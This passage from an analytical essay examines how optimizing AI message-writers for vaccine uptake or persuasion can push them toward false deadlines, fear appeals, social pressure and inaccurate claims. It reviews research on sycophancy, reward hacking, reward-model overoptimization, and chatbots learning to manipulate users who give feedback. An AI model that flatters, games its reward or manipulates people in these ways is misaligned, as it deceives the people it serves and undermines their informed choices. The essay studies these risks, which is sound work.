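If the uptake figures were reversed, to 13% for evidence, 11% for narrative and 10% for false urgency, the same weak penalty would take evidence messages from 70% to 95% of the total, and false deadlines would almost vanish. The training method would be unchanged, and the clinic would still be indifferent to people's reasons. The formula therefore gives the size of the drift for any set of response rates, but finding its direction requires data on how people respond.

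In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for any trait a message can have. Even if nobody rewards the trait itself, training increases it when the starting model's messages with the trait tend to have a larger exp(r(m)/β) than its messages without it, and reduces it when they tend to have a smaller one. The paper is about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. For questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer, the researchers used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from a batch then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

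When training is gentle, comparing average rewards is enough to predict which kind of message becomes more common. When it is aggressive, a few exceptional messages can matter more than the average. Suppose every evidence message wins over 10% of readers, while 99 in 100 emotional messages win over 9% and the other one wins over 16%. Emotional messages do worse on average (9.07%), and gentle training (β = 0.05) makes them rarer. Under more aggressive training (β = 0.01), the ratio of emotional to evidence messages more than quadruples, and the exceptional message makes up nearly all of the emotional ones. A campaign could therefore run a sound trial, find that fear does slightly worse than facts on average, and still end up with a model that writes frightening messages.

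### Subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait

The last row of the table shows the obvious remedy, which is to penalize the trait. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a trait from increasing, which is 0.026 in this example. A penalty of that size holds false deadlines at 5%, and a penalty of 0.03 pushes them slightly lower. The clinic's uptake is about one percentage point lower than with training on uptake alone.

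The difficulty is that a person or software has to recognize false deadlines during training. If the detector catches nine in ten, false urgency still nearly doubles, to about 10% of messages. Two-thirds of those are the kind the detector misses, because training has selected for them. False deadlines are also among the easier things to detect, since the clinic knows its own opening dates. One-sided statistics would be much harder to detect.

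### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

So far the reward has measured what the clinic asked for, and uptake rose. A separate problem arises when the reward is a stand-in for uptake, such as clicks or a reward model's score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A text reading "Important message about your health, tap here" might get many clicks but lead to very few vaccinations.

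Machine learning researchers call this failure reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the stand-in rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms earns more true reward. If the stand-in rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

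That second case is unusual. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can assign any probabilities to its actions, as a language model does with its words, a stand-in is safe in this sense only if it ranks everything as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is very strict. Their result shows that optimizing a stand-in could make things worse in some cases, but not that a particular training run will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition that is easier to apply, under which reward hacking has occurred if the trained model does worse on the true goal than the model it started from.

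Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized responses for a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Training the small models on more data improved results and reduced this divergence, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models barely beat chance. In their set-up, penalizing departures from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

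A model can be optimized further safely when its reward model has learned from more feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the useful KL distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million, which is more than a single clinic will ever have.

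But a penalty set to avoid reward hacking does not necessarily prevent drift. In the worked example, false deadlines rise from 5% to 42% of messages over a KL distance of 0.68. Writing four drafts and sending the one with the best score moves a system about that far. Gao and colleagues studied distances of up to about 10. In real training, some of the distance would come from changes unrelated to false deadlines, but a large change in the mix of appeals can still add little KL distance.

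The penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the stand-in as the true value plus an error. If very large errors are extremely rare and unrelated to the true value, training with a penalty still improves the true value. If they are not rare enough, a model can get a very high reward while staying close to its starting point and achieving almost nothing of value. Uptake can't go above 100%, which limits the damage, but a reward model's score often has no upper limit.

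Adding the real goal to the reward isn't always enough either. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system gets a large reward for reaching its goal and a small one for a step on the way there. It gets the most reward by staying at that step forever. A chatbot rewarded a little for every reply and a lot for a booking could have the same problem, because a booking ends the conversation.

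### Informed choice is invisible to an uptake count

Even a perfect count of uptake doesn't measure how people decided. *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions* describes an informed choice as one based on the best current evidence that also reflects the person's own values. An uptake count records a 1 both for a woman who weighed the evidence before coming to her screening appointment and for one who came because a text frightened her. It records a 0 for everyone who stayed home, whether they had thought about it or never opened the letter.

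Breast cancer screening saves some lives, but it also finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, which is called overdiagnosis. An Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, gave women either a standard online brochure or a decision aid that set out benefits, harms and controversies. Among the 1,001 women who completed the study, 43.9% of those given the decision aid made an informed choice, compared with 36.9% of those given the brochure, and 38.3% knew about overdiagnosis, compared with 25.2%. Attendance was almost the same, at 84% with the decision aid and 83% with the brochure. Fewer than half of the women who entered the trial completed it, so the exact figures are uncertain. But on these figures, a system rewarded for attendance would have earned almost the same reward for the brochure as for the decision aid, even though the decision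 aid informed women better.

*Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* reports a French trial in which some women received a decision aid with their screening invitation, and fewer of them attended. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the aid had probably done its main job of informing the decision. Training a model on attendance would have counted the aid as a failure and given the model a reason to prefer the less informative invitation.

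*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result. If a system divides limited resources among several things and its reward counts only some of them, optimization that converges drives the rest to their minimum. In a text message, the limited resource is space. A sentence about side effects takes up room that a more persuasive sentence could use, so optimization removes it unless it helps uptake. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would slow this down, and requiring every text to mention side effects would raise the minimum.

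### Why real uptake teaches slowly

A clinic that wants to avoid stand-ins can train on vaccinations themselves, but it will need a lot of patients. The usual formula for the number of people needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two uptake rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 11%, the bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.0979 = 0.1879. Multiplying it by (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 14,700 people per version. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

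The reason is that each patient supplies very little information. A patient either gets the shot or doesn't, and at these rates the ordinary variation from one patient to the next is about 30 percentage points, while the messages differ by only one point. A larger difference, such as 10% versus 13%, takes only about 1,800 people per version to detect, so a clinic in the worked example would discover the effect of false deadlines long before it learned whether stories work better than evidence. Learning is even harder for a language model that writes a new text for every patient, because no two patients test the same message.

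Stand-ins for the real outcome are very tempting because differences in them can be detected with far fewer people. In the flu-shot trial by Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, detecting the five-point gap in yes replies takes about 1,300 people per version. Detecting the 1.4-point gap in vaccinations, if it was real, would have taken about 18,000 per version.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user ratings cost developers nothing, but that people may rate a reply highly before its bad effects appear. They argue that training on feedback always gives a system an incentive to influence whoever supplies it, by any means that work. Models they trained on feedback from simulated users learned to do this.

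A model can be trained to persuade a simulated audience instead of real people. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model to persuade another model, partly because human evaluation is subjective and expensive. They cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human ratings poorly. They also had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the simulated audience's changes of mind generally looked reasonable. That is some reassurance, but a real person, such as a tired parent, might not respond in the same way. Since the direction of drift depends on which appeals earn more reward, errors in the simulated audience could change that direction as well as add noise. For example, a simulated audience that responds too strongly to statistics could train a model towards evidence when real patients prefer stories, or the reverse.

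### Whether lost trust would correct the drift

The most hopeful objection to this prediction is that manipulation stops working once it has made patients stop trusting the clinic. Over enough contacts, honest messages should then get more uptake, and training on uptake would favor them.

A false deadline can lose more bookings than it gains. If it raises the response by three points today but lowers the response to every later text by half a point, its advantage is gone after six more texts. Software that credits each text only with its own bookings misses this loss, because it appears as a weaker response to whatever the patient receives next, which may well be an honest evidence message. If the software assigns messages at random each time, the lost trust lowers the response to every version equally, and the false deadline still comes out ahead. To measure the loss, the clinic would have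 to follow each patient's responses for months and reward the software for the results of the whole sequence, which would make the data shortage worse.

For a lie to damage the sender's reputation, patients also have to detect it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller whose public honesty score falls only when somebody detects a lie. If the seller lies about half of its bad products and buyers detect one lie in ten, the score settles at about 91%, while the true honesty rate is 50%. In the model, all the profit from managing a reputation comes from that gap, and it vanishes if buyers know how many lies go undetected and correct for them. Patients who respond to a false deadline are especially unlikely to detect the lie, because they came in before the deadline and had no reason to try again after it.

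What economists call Bayesian persuasion works even when people know exactly what the sender is doing. Suppose the flu vaccine is a good match in 30% of seasons, and patients come only if they think a good match is at least 50% likely. A clinic that always reports the match honestly gets them to come in 30% of seasons. If it instead recommends the shot in every good season and in three-sevenths of the poor ones, it recommends the shot in 60% of seasons. The match is good in half of those, so patients who know the policy still come each time the clinic recommends the shot.

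Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, examines what happens if people begin to suspect that such recommendations are worthless and check them against past results. Trust erodes only if doing what the sender wants reveals whether the recommendation was right. Used-car buyers, for example, soon learn whether the car is good. If cars turn out badly often enough, buyers stop listening and stop buying, so they never see evidence that would restore their trust. Full honesty can then be the better policy for a seller who cares about the future and whose buyers lose trust easily. But if acting on the message reveals nothing, people never stop trusting it and the sender has no reason to change. Preventive medicine is closer to this second case, because someone who gets a flu shot and stays well can't tell whether the shot was responsible.

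Finally, the sender has to be the one harmed by the loss of trust, but distrust often spreads to others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. These are the explanations of people who were already hesitant, so they don't establish that the communication caused the skepticism. If it did, other people's messages about Covid also harmed clinics offering measles shots.

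The risk of losing trust is therefore most likely to restrain a clinic that texts the same families for years about things they can check and counts their later responses. It is less likely to restrain a campaign that closes after election day, because the campaign has hardly any later responses to lose.

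## Which appeals work in health and civic campaigns written by people

Whether training on uptake favors fear and stories depends on how people respond to them, which researchers were measuring long before language models could write. The results vary with the outcome measured. In studies of attitudes and intentions, frightening messages do better than calm ones, and stories have a slight effect. In studies that count vaccinations, messages differ little in effect, and the best performer is usually a short reminder that a dose is waiting. In studies of voter turnout, social pressure has beaten other appeals by a wide margin.

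### Fear appeals

The broadest evidence on fear comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), which combined 248 samples totaling about 27,000 people. Compared with a milder message or none, frightening messages had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A d of 0.29 means that about 61% of the people who saw a frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, where 50% would mean no effect.

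Telling people what they could do about the danger roughly doubled the effect, from 0.21 to 0.43. The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarizes. In this theory, frightened people try to stop being frightened, either by dealing with the danger or by dealing with the feeling, for example by deciding that the message is exaggerated. A parent who reads "Flu can put a healthy child in hospital" could do either, but adding "the clinic gives free shots until eight tonight" makes it easier to deal with the danger. The added sentence is also plain, useful information, so a system trained on uptake would have some reason to keep it. *Misinformation lingers in memory* notes that fear also seems to work better for one-time actions, such as a vaccination, than for repeated ones, such as taking a daily pill.

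Scholars and institutions have disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals work, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has favored them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, has called them ineffective. Critics argue that fear makes people defensive and changes behavior only in rare cases.

For vaccines, the dispute is hard to settle. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles. In general, fear improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information. Only one study measured behavior. It compared a tetanus flipchart with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccination. One study can't show that fear never works, but the belief that fear gets people vaccinated rests almost entirely on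 what people say they will do.

Some frightening messages about vaccines have backfired. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) showed 1,759 American parents either one of four messages about the measles vaccine or a text on an unrelated subject. None of the four made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. Photographs of sick children increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism, and a dramatic story about a baby who nearly died of measles increased the belief that the vaccine has serious side effects. Correcting the autism myth with evidence reduced belief in it, but also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents who were already most hostile to vaccines.

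Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which seems to contradict Nyhan and colleagues' results. Both could be right if most frightening messages help a little and a few backfire. Nyhan and colleagues measured only beliefs and intentions, and the drop in intentions appeared in one subgroup, so nobody knows whether their messages would have reduced vaccination.

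### Stories and statistics

Stories are less persuasive on average than fear appeals. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.063 between hearing a narrative and being persuaded, which means the narrative accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in how people respond.

The format of a narrative seems to matter more than the story. Nan (2026) explains in *Vaccine communication* that audio and video narratives changed attitudes and behavior, while printed ones had no significant effect. Narratives worked for prevention and screening but not for getting people to stop a behavior such as smoking. A text message is print, so these results give a clinic little reason to expect that a 40-word anecdote about someone's flu will bring in many patients. A phone bot that tells the story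 aloud might do better.

Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared statistics with stories across 15 studies in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Their explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. If that is right, researchers testing the same two messages could recommend different ones depending on whether they ask people "Is the vaccine effective?" or "Will you get it?"

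Nan describes an experiment in which messages about HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, made people feel more at risk when they combined a story with statistics than when they used only one of the two. First-person stories raised the sense of risk more than third-person ones.

One trial compared how facts and stories affected whether people got vaccinated, as reported by the participants themselves. Vecino-Ortiz, Guzman-Tordecilla and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of mobile phone messaging to support COVID-19 vaccination in Colombia*, recruited 2,409 adults who had not had all their recommended doses. Participants received recorded calls twice a week for seven weeks. One group heard facts about safety and effectiveness in a neutral tone, another heard real people's testimonials in an emotional tone, and a third heard facts in some weeks and testimonials in others. A control group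 was only asked about vaccination. Everyone received about a dollar of phone credit per completed call.

The three kinds of message did about equally well. At any given point in the trial, people who heard facts reported vaccination at 1.41 times the control group's rate, compared with 1.45 times for testimonials and 1.71 times for a mixture of the two. The plausible ranges overlap heavily (1.14 to 1.77 for facts, 1.11 to 1.88 for testimonials), so the trial provides no evidence that emotional stories worked better than facts.

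It is less clear whether any of the messages worked. Those rates come from an analysis of how soon people reported a vaccination. A simpler comparison of how many ever reported one found no benefit. Among people who already had at least one dose, a benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how many calls people had completed and whether they had passed a short quiz on the message. People who complete more calls and pass the quiz may already be more favorable to vaccines, and the control group had no quiz. The control group also lost 52% of its members during the study, compared with 36 to 42% in the other groups.

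Strong feelings can hold people's attention without persuading them. Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026), in *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, showed 86 students videos about Covid vaccination while recording their heart rate, sweating and frowning. Some videos moved between negative and positive emotions, and others stayed positive throughout. The videos with emotional shifts produced stronger physical reactions, but they also made students more skeptical and less favorable to the university's vaccination policy. The study was small, covered one campus and measured attitudes rather than behavior, but it suggests that rewarding a system for engagement could favor messages that backfire.

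### Reminders that a dose is waiting

Since 2020, several very large trials have used vaccination records to measure outcomes. Most are megastudies, which test many messages on one population at the same time. The first, *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021), sent 19 different flu texts to patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered Through Text Messages* (Patel, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) gave the results for the whole flu season. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 flu texts on Walmart customers. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight sets of texts about Covid boosters on customers of CVS, a pharmacy chain.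 The table also includes the UCLA trial of first Covid doses. Gains are in percentage points over people who got none of the trial's messages.

| Trial | People | Average gain | Best message | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu shots at a doctor's visit (Patel and colleagues) | 74,811 | 1.8 | A shot is "reserved for you", sent twice | 3.1 |
| Flu shots at Walmart (Milkman and colleagues) | 689,693 | 2.0 | A shot is "waiting for you", sent twice | 2.9 |
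| First Covid dose at UCLA (Dai and colleagues) | 93,354 | 3.6 | "Claim your dose" | 4.1 |
| Covid boosters at CVS (Milkman and colleagues) | 3,662,548 | 1.05 | A suggested day, time and pharmacy | 1.2 |

In all four trials, sending a message mattered more than which message it was. Patel and colleagues could not rule out that all 19 of their flu texts worked equally well. A text with a vivid video about getting the flu gained 1.5 points, one with a different flu video gained 2.8, and one with a video about the importance of exercise gained 1.3. Each of these figures could easily be off by more than a point. Appeals to protect a vulnerable relative ranked in the middle, and a joke about the flu ranked near the bottom.

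The Walmart results look worse for fear, but they partly reflect how many times each text was sent. *Text Reminders to Increase Vaccine Uptake* (Milkman, 2023) ranks all 22 texts, and the least effective one asked people to think about places where they might catch the flu. Walmart sent that text only once, while most of the best performers went out twice, several days apart, and repetition itself helped, according to *A guide to megastudies*. Among texts sent twice, three days apart, which are fairer to compare, a bare reminder to get a flu shot did slightly better than texts about protecting oneself or protecting others. It came third overall, behind two versions of "waiting for you".

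The CVS study had enough customers to detect tiny differences between messages. The baseline message, which said that a booster was recommended and waiting, raised uptake within 30 days by 1.0 percentage point. The gain was 1.1 points when the message added that Covid infections were high in the customer's county, and 0.95 points when it added links and a phone number to counter misinformation. The free taxi ride mentioned in the paper's title also did no better than the baseline.

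The advantage of "reserved" and "waiting" wording is fairly well established but small. The cleanest test is a UCLA trial that randomly assigned who got the phrase "claim your dose". The phrase raised vaccination rates by 1.1 percentage points at UCLA and by 0.9 points when vaccinations anywhere were counted. Saccardo and colleagues later found that it also helped with boosters. But when Patel and colleagues analyzed which features the more successful flu texts shared, the link with "reserved" was no longer statistically clear by the end of the season. In the follow-up trial by Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, "reserved" beat sending nothing, as Scimex's *Telling people that 'a flu shot has been reserved for you'* reports, but didn't clearly beat "flu shots will be available". These results are all consistent with an advantage of about one percentage point.

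A winning message's measured gain is also likely to be too high, which *A guide to megastudies* calls the winner's curse. Among 22 messages of similar quality, the one that finishes first has probably had some luck and will probably show a smaller gain in its next trial.

### Is a reserved dose an honest reason?

These winning messages are mostly harmless, but "reserved" is true only if somebody has set a dose aside. Follow-up experiments described in *A guide to megastudies* suggest that the similar phrase "waiting for you" works partly because it conveys exclusivity, although anyone can get a flu shot at Walmart.

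A health system can solve this problem by making the message true, in this case by having the doctor order the shot in advance. At Penn Medicine, patients were 28% more likely to get the shot if they received a text and their doctor already had an order waiting, Penn Today reports. That figure covers the text and the order together, so it doesn't show how much the text contributed.

### More vaccinations or just earlier ones

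Some of these gains come from people who would have been vaccinated a little later anyway. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (Patel, Fogel and colleagues, 2022) tested texting a reserved vaccination date to employees of a health system that required Covid shots. After two weeks, compliance was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the control group. After four weeks, close to the employer's deadline, the difference was no longer significant. UCLA's second reminder showed a similar pattern. It raised vaccinations at any location by 1.0 percentage point after two weeks, but by four weeks the gain was 0.7 points and no longer significant.

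Which message works best can also depend on when results are measured. In the CVS trial, the text about local infection rates had the second-largest gain after 30 days. After 90 days it ranked sixth of eight, slightly behind the baseline message, and a text saying that the CDC recommended boosters had moved up to first. The differences are fractions of a percentage point, and the one between the infection-rate text and the baseline could be due to chance. Still, an urgent message may mostly get people vaccinated sooner, and software rewarded for one-month results would then overestimate the message's effect. Earlier vaccination does have some value during an outbreak, though.

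### What people predict and what they do

People often don't do what they intend to do, even before any message is involved. Milkman cites earlier studies in which 78% of people who said they would get a flu vaccine did so, compared with 70% for cancer screening and 46% for voting in New Jersey in 2009.

Asking people which message will work isn't much better. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted that "waiting for you" would work best at Walmart, and both groups wrongly expected the free rides to do more than ordinary reminders at CVS. At UCLA, Saccardo and colleagues tested texts inviting people to get a Covid booster and a flu shot in one visit. Experts and laypeople had expected these texts to help, but the study found no detectable gain over a simple reminder. A reward model trained on people's judgments of which message is more persuasive would learn the same mistakes.

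The UCLA misconceptions video raised vaccination intentions online but did not raise vaccinations among patients. The researchers could require people in the online study to watch it, but fewer than 21% of the patients who were sent the link did. A convincing explanation of the evidence can still fail if people don't open it, and the two-minute video format, rather than the evidence, may have been why so few patients watched.

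The text-message trials don't show that emotion fails to change behavior. A pharmacy can't easily evoke terror or grief in a text of a few dozen words, and the trials mostly reached people who had little against vaccines. CVS included only customers who had already had their first Covid vaccinations. UCLA's first reminder worked better on patients with a recent flu shot, by 2.3 points. In Colombia, the calls had no clear effect on people who had never had a dose, though there were only 226 of them. Nearly all the good behavioral evidence is about getting willing people to the clinic, which is a different task from changing an unwilling person's mind.

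Messages may not be the best tool for changing minds. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes a Swedish trial in which paying people $24 raised Covid vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, while nudges using health information and social networks had no detectable effect. However, the CVS researchers point out that cash rewards for Covid vaccination have been surprisingly ineffective in the United States.

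### Social pressure and voting

Researchers can measure whether turnout appeals change behavior, because official records show who voted. The best-known test is *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* by Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008). Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they randomly assigned about 180,000 households to five groups. Four groups got a letter urging them to do their civic duty and vote, and three of the four versions added increasing amounts of pressure.

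| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Civic duty, and researchers will be checking whether you vote | 32.2% |
| Civic duty, and your household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Civic duty, and your household's and your neighbors' voting records | 37.8% |

The last letter opened with the question "What if your neighbors knew whether you voted?" It listed who on the street had voted in earlier elections and said an updated list would follow after the election. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times as much as the appeal to civic duty alone. The voting records were accurate, but the letter gave no information about the candidates or what was at stake. It worked because people didn't want to be seen as nonvoters.

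Just telling people what others do is much weaker. At Walmart, a text saying that more Americans were getting flu shots than in the past did slightly better than average, and one adding that 45% of Americans get the shot did slightly worse. Neither text warned people that their neighbors would find out whether they got the shot. The prospect of exposure seems to account for most of the Michigan letter's effect, and privacy law stops American clinics from using it.

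Such letters might anger some recipients into not voting. If that happened in Michigan, the letter led far more people to vote than to stay home, because the 8.1 points is the net effect. Recipients might also vote but resent the sender, which turnout records can't show. Campaigns worried about this from the start. Mann (2010), in *Is There Backlash to Social Pressure?*, tested letters with softer language in a statewide experiment. They still raised turnout, but by much less than the neighbors letter had.

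Before the 2016 Iowa caucuses, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent out mailers headed "Voting violation" that graded recipients and their neighbors on turnout. Within days, Iowa's secretary of state publicly condemned the mailers and pointed out that voting too seldom is not a violation. Cruz won the caucuses, but because the mailing wasn't an experiment, it is impossible to say whether it helped or hurt him.

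### What a system would learn from each response

A system rewarded for people's stated intentions would gain some advantage from recorded testimonials and from fear appeals, especially those that include instructions. What it learned could depend on the exact survey question. The results of Zebregs and colleagues suggest that it would favor statistics if rewarded for changes in belief, but stories if rewarded for changes in intention.

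If the system also had data on who its readers were, it might learn to stereotype them. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* (Courbet, Jacquemier and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of a French government message asking people to stay home during the pandemic. Appeals to authority worked better on men, and appeals to concern for others worked better on women. These differences appeared only among people whose politics differed from the president's. The experiment measured the attitudes and intentions of 1,116 people, but not whether they stayed home.

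A system rewarded for vaccinations would mostly learn to send reminders, to repeat them and to describe the dose as reserved. It would have little evidence for learning anything else. With the weak penalty from the clinic example (β = 0.01), the gap between the best and worst message sets at CVS would increase the frequency of the best relative to the worst by a factor of only about 1.3. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly 140,000 patients per message. With fewer patients, the rewards would often reflect chance, and the system could come to prefer any kind of message.

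An AI system optimized for uptake might learn to leave out information about possible risks. Nan describes research in which openness about a vaccine's possible risks temporarily reduced acceptance but eventually strengthened trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't raise acceptance and may have eroded trust. A system rewarded for this month's vaccinations would register only the drop in acceptance. The messages tested in these trials also included no false deadlines or invented figures, so the results don't measure how well such messages would work.

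Optimizing for turnout would shift a system's choice of messages much more. Under the same weak penalty, the 6.3-point gap between the civic duty letter and the neighbors letter would multiply the ratio of neighbors letters to civic duty letters by more than 500. The system would need only about 900 voters per letter to detect a gap that large. A language model with access to the voting records could write a neighbors letter even if nobody had put one on an approved list.

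## Experiments with AI persuaders: what changes minds and what produces action

People wrote all the reminders and letters discussed above ahead of time, and a text message has room for only a sentence or two. A chatbot can argue with someone for ten minutes and respond to each objection. Researchers have run very large experiments on such conversations, mostly about politics, and the results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. Chatbots that make many factual claims have generally been best at changing opinions, although some of the claims were false. When the goal was to get people to sign a petition, giving them facts about the issue worked less well than any other approach tested.

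### The effect of packing in facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

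The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told the model to use lots of facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, to point out that people like the participant agreed, to argue like a British parliamentarian, to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing), or to tie the position to the participant's moral values (moral reframing). The eighth let the model choose among all of these strategies.

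The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o produced more than 25 such claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

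A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. Conversations also moved people 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model, which matters for anyone applying these results to text messages. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor individually tailored messages clearly beat a generic one.

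### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check all 466,769 claims that the chatbots made. On a sample, the model's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. The chatbots' claims were accurate 81% of the time, but the prompts and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under the information prompt and 78% under the others. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate.

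In the test most relevant to a message-writing system, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open models from Meta, one small and one large, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. The models made about one more claim per conversation, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The small model, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points on average.

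The extra claims and errors were drift, since nobody had asked for them, and they moved the replies towards appeals to evidence, at least in form. This was a mild case because the software chose among replies without changing the language model. Picking the best of 12 shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 (log 12 − 11/12). All 12 replies also followed the same prompt, so the reward model couldn't switch a conversation from stories to statistics or the reverse. Training that changed the language model could shift replies further.

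The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Meta model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors most likely occur because a model runs short of good supporting facts when generating 25 of them.

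Persuasion and accuracy may not have to conflict. Among models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised its accuracy by 4.9 points, although it didn't make the model detectably more persuasive. But when model, prompt and training were combined to maximize persuasion, chatbots moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

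### Is it really the facts?

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the American conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards a candidate on a 100-point scale. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 strategies that the researchers looked for in the transcripts. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive.

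In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The ordinary chatbot arguing for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, while one told to avoid facts raised it by 2.5 points. Removing facts made no significant difference to stated vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either of the leading candidates in Poland. Facts clearly mattered to stated votes for one of the four candidates, although vote choice is a blunter measure than the 100-point scale.

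Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, warn that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general, which would exaggerate how much facts matter. They tested the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on its side.

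| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
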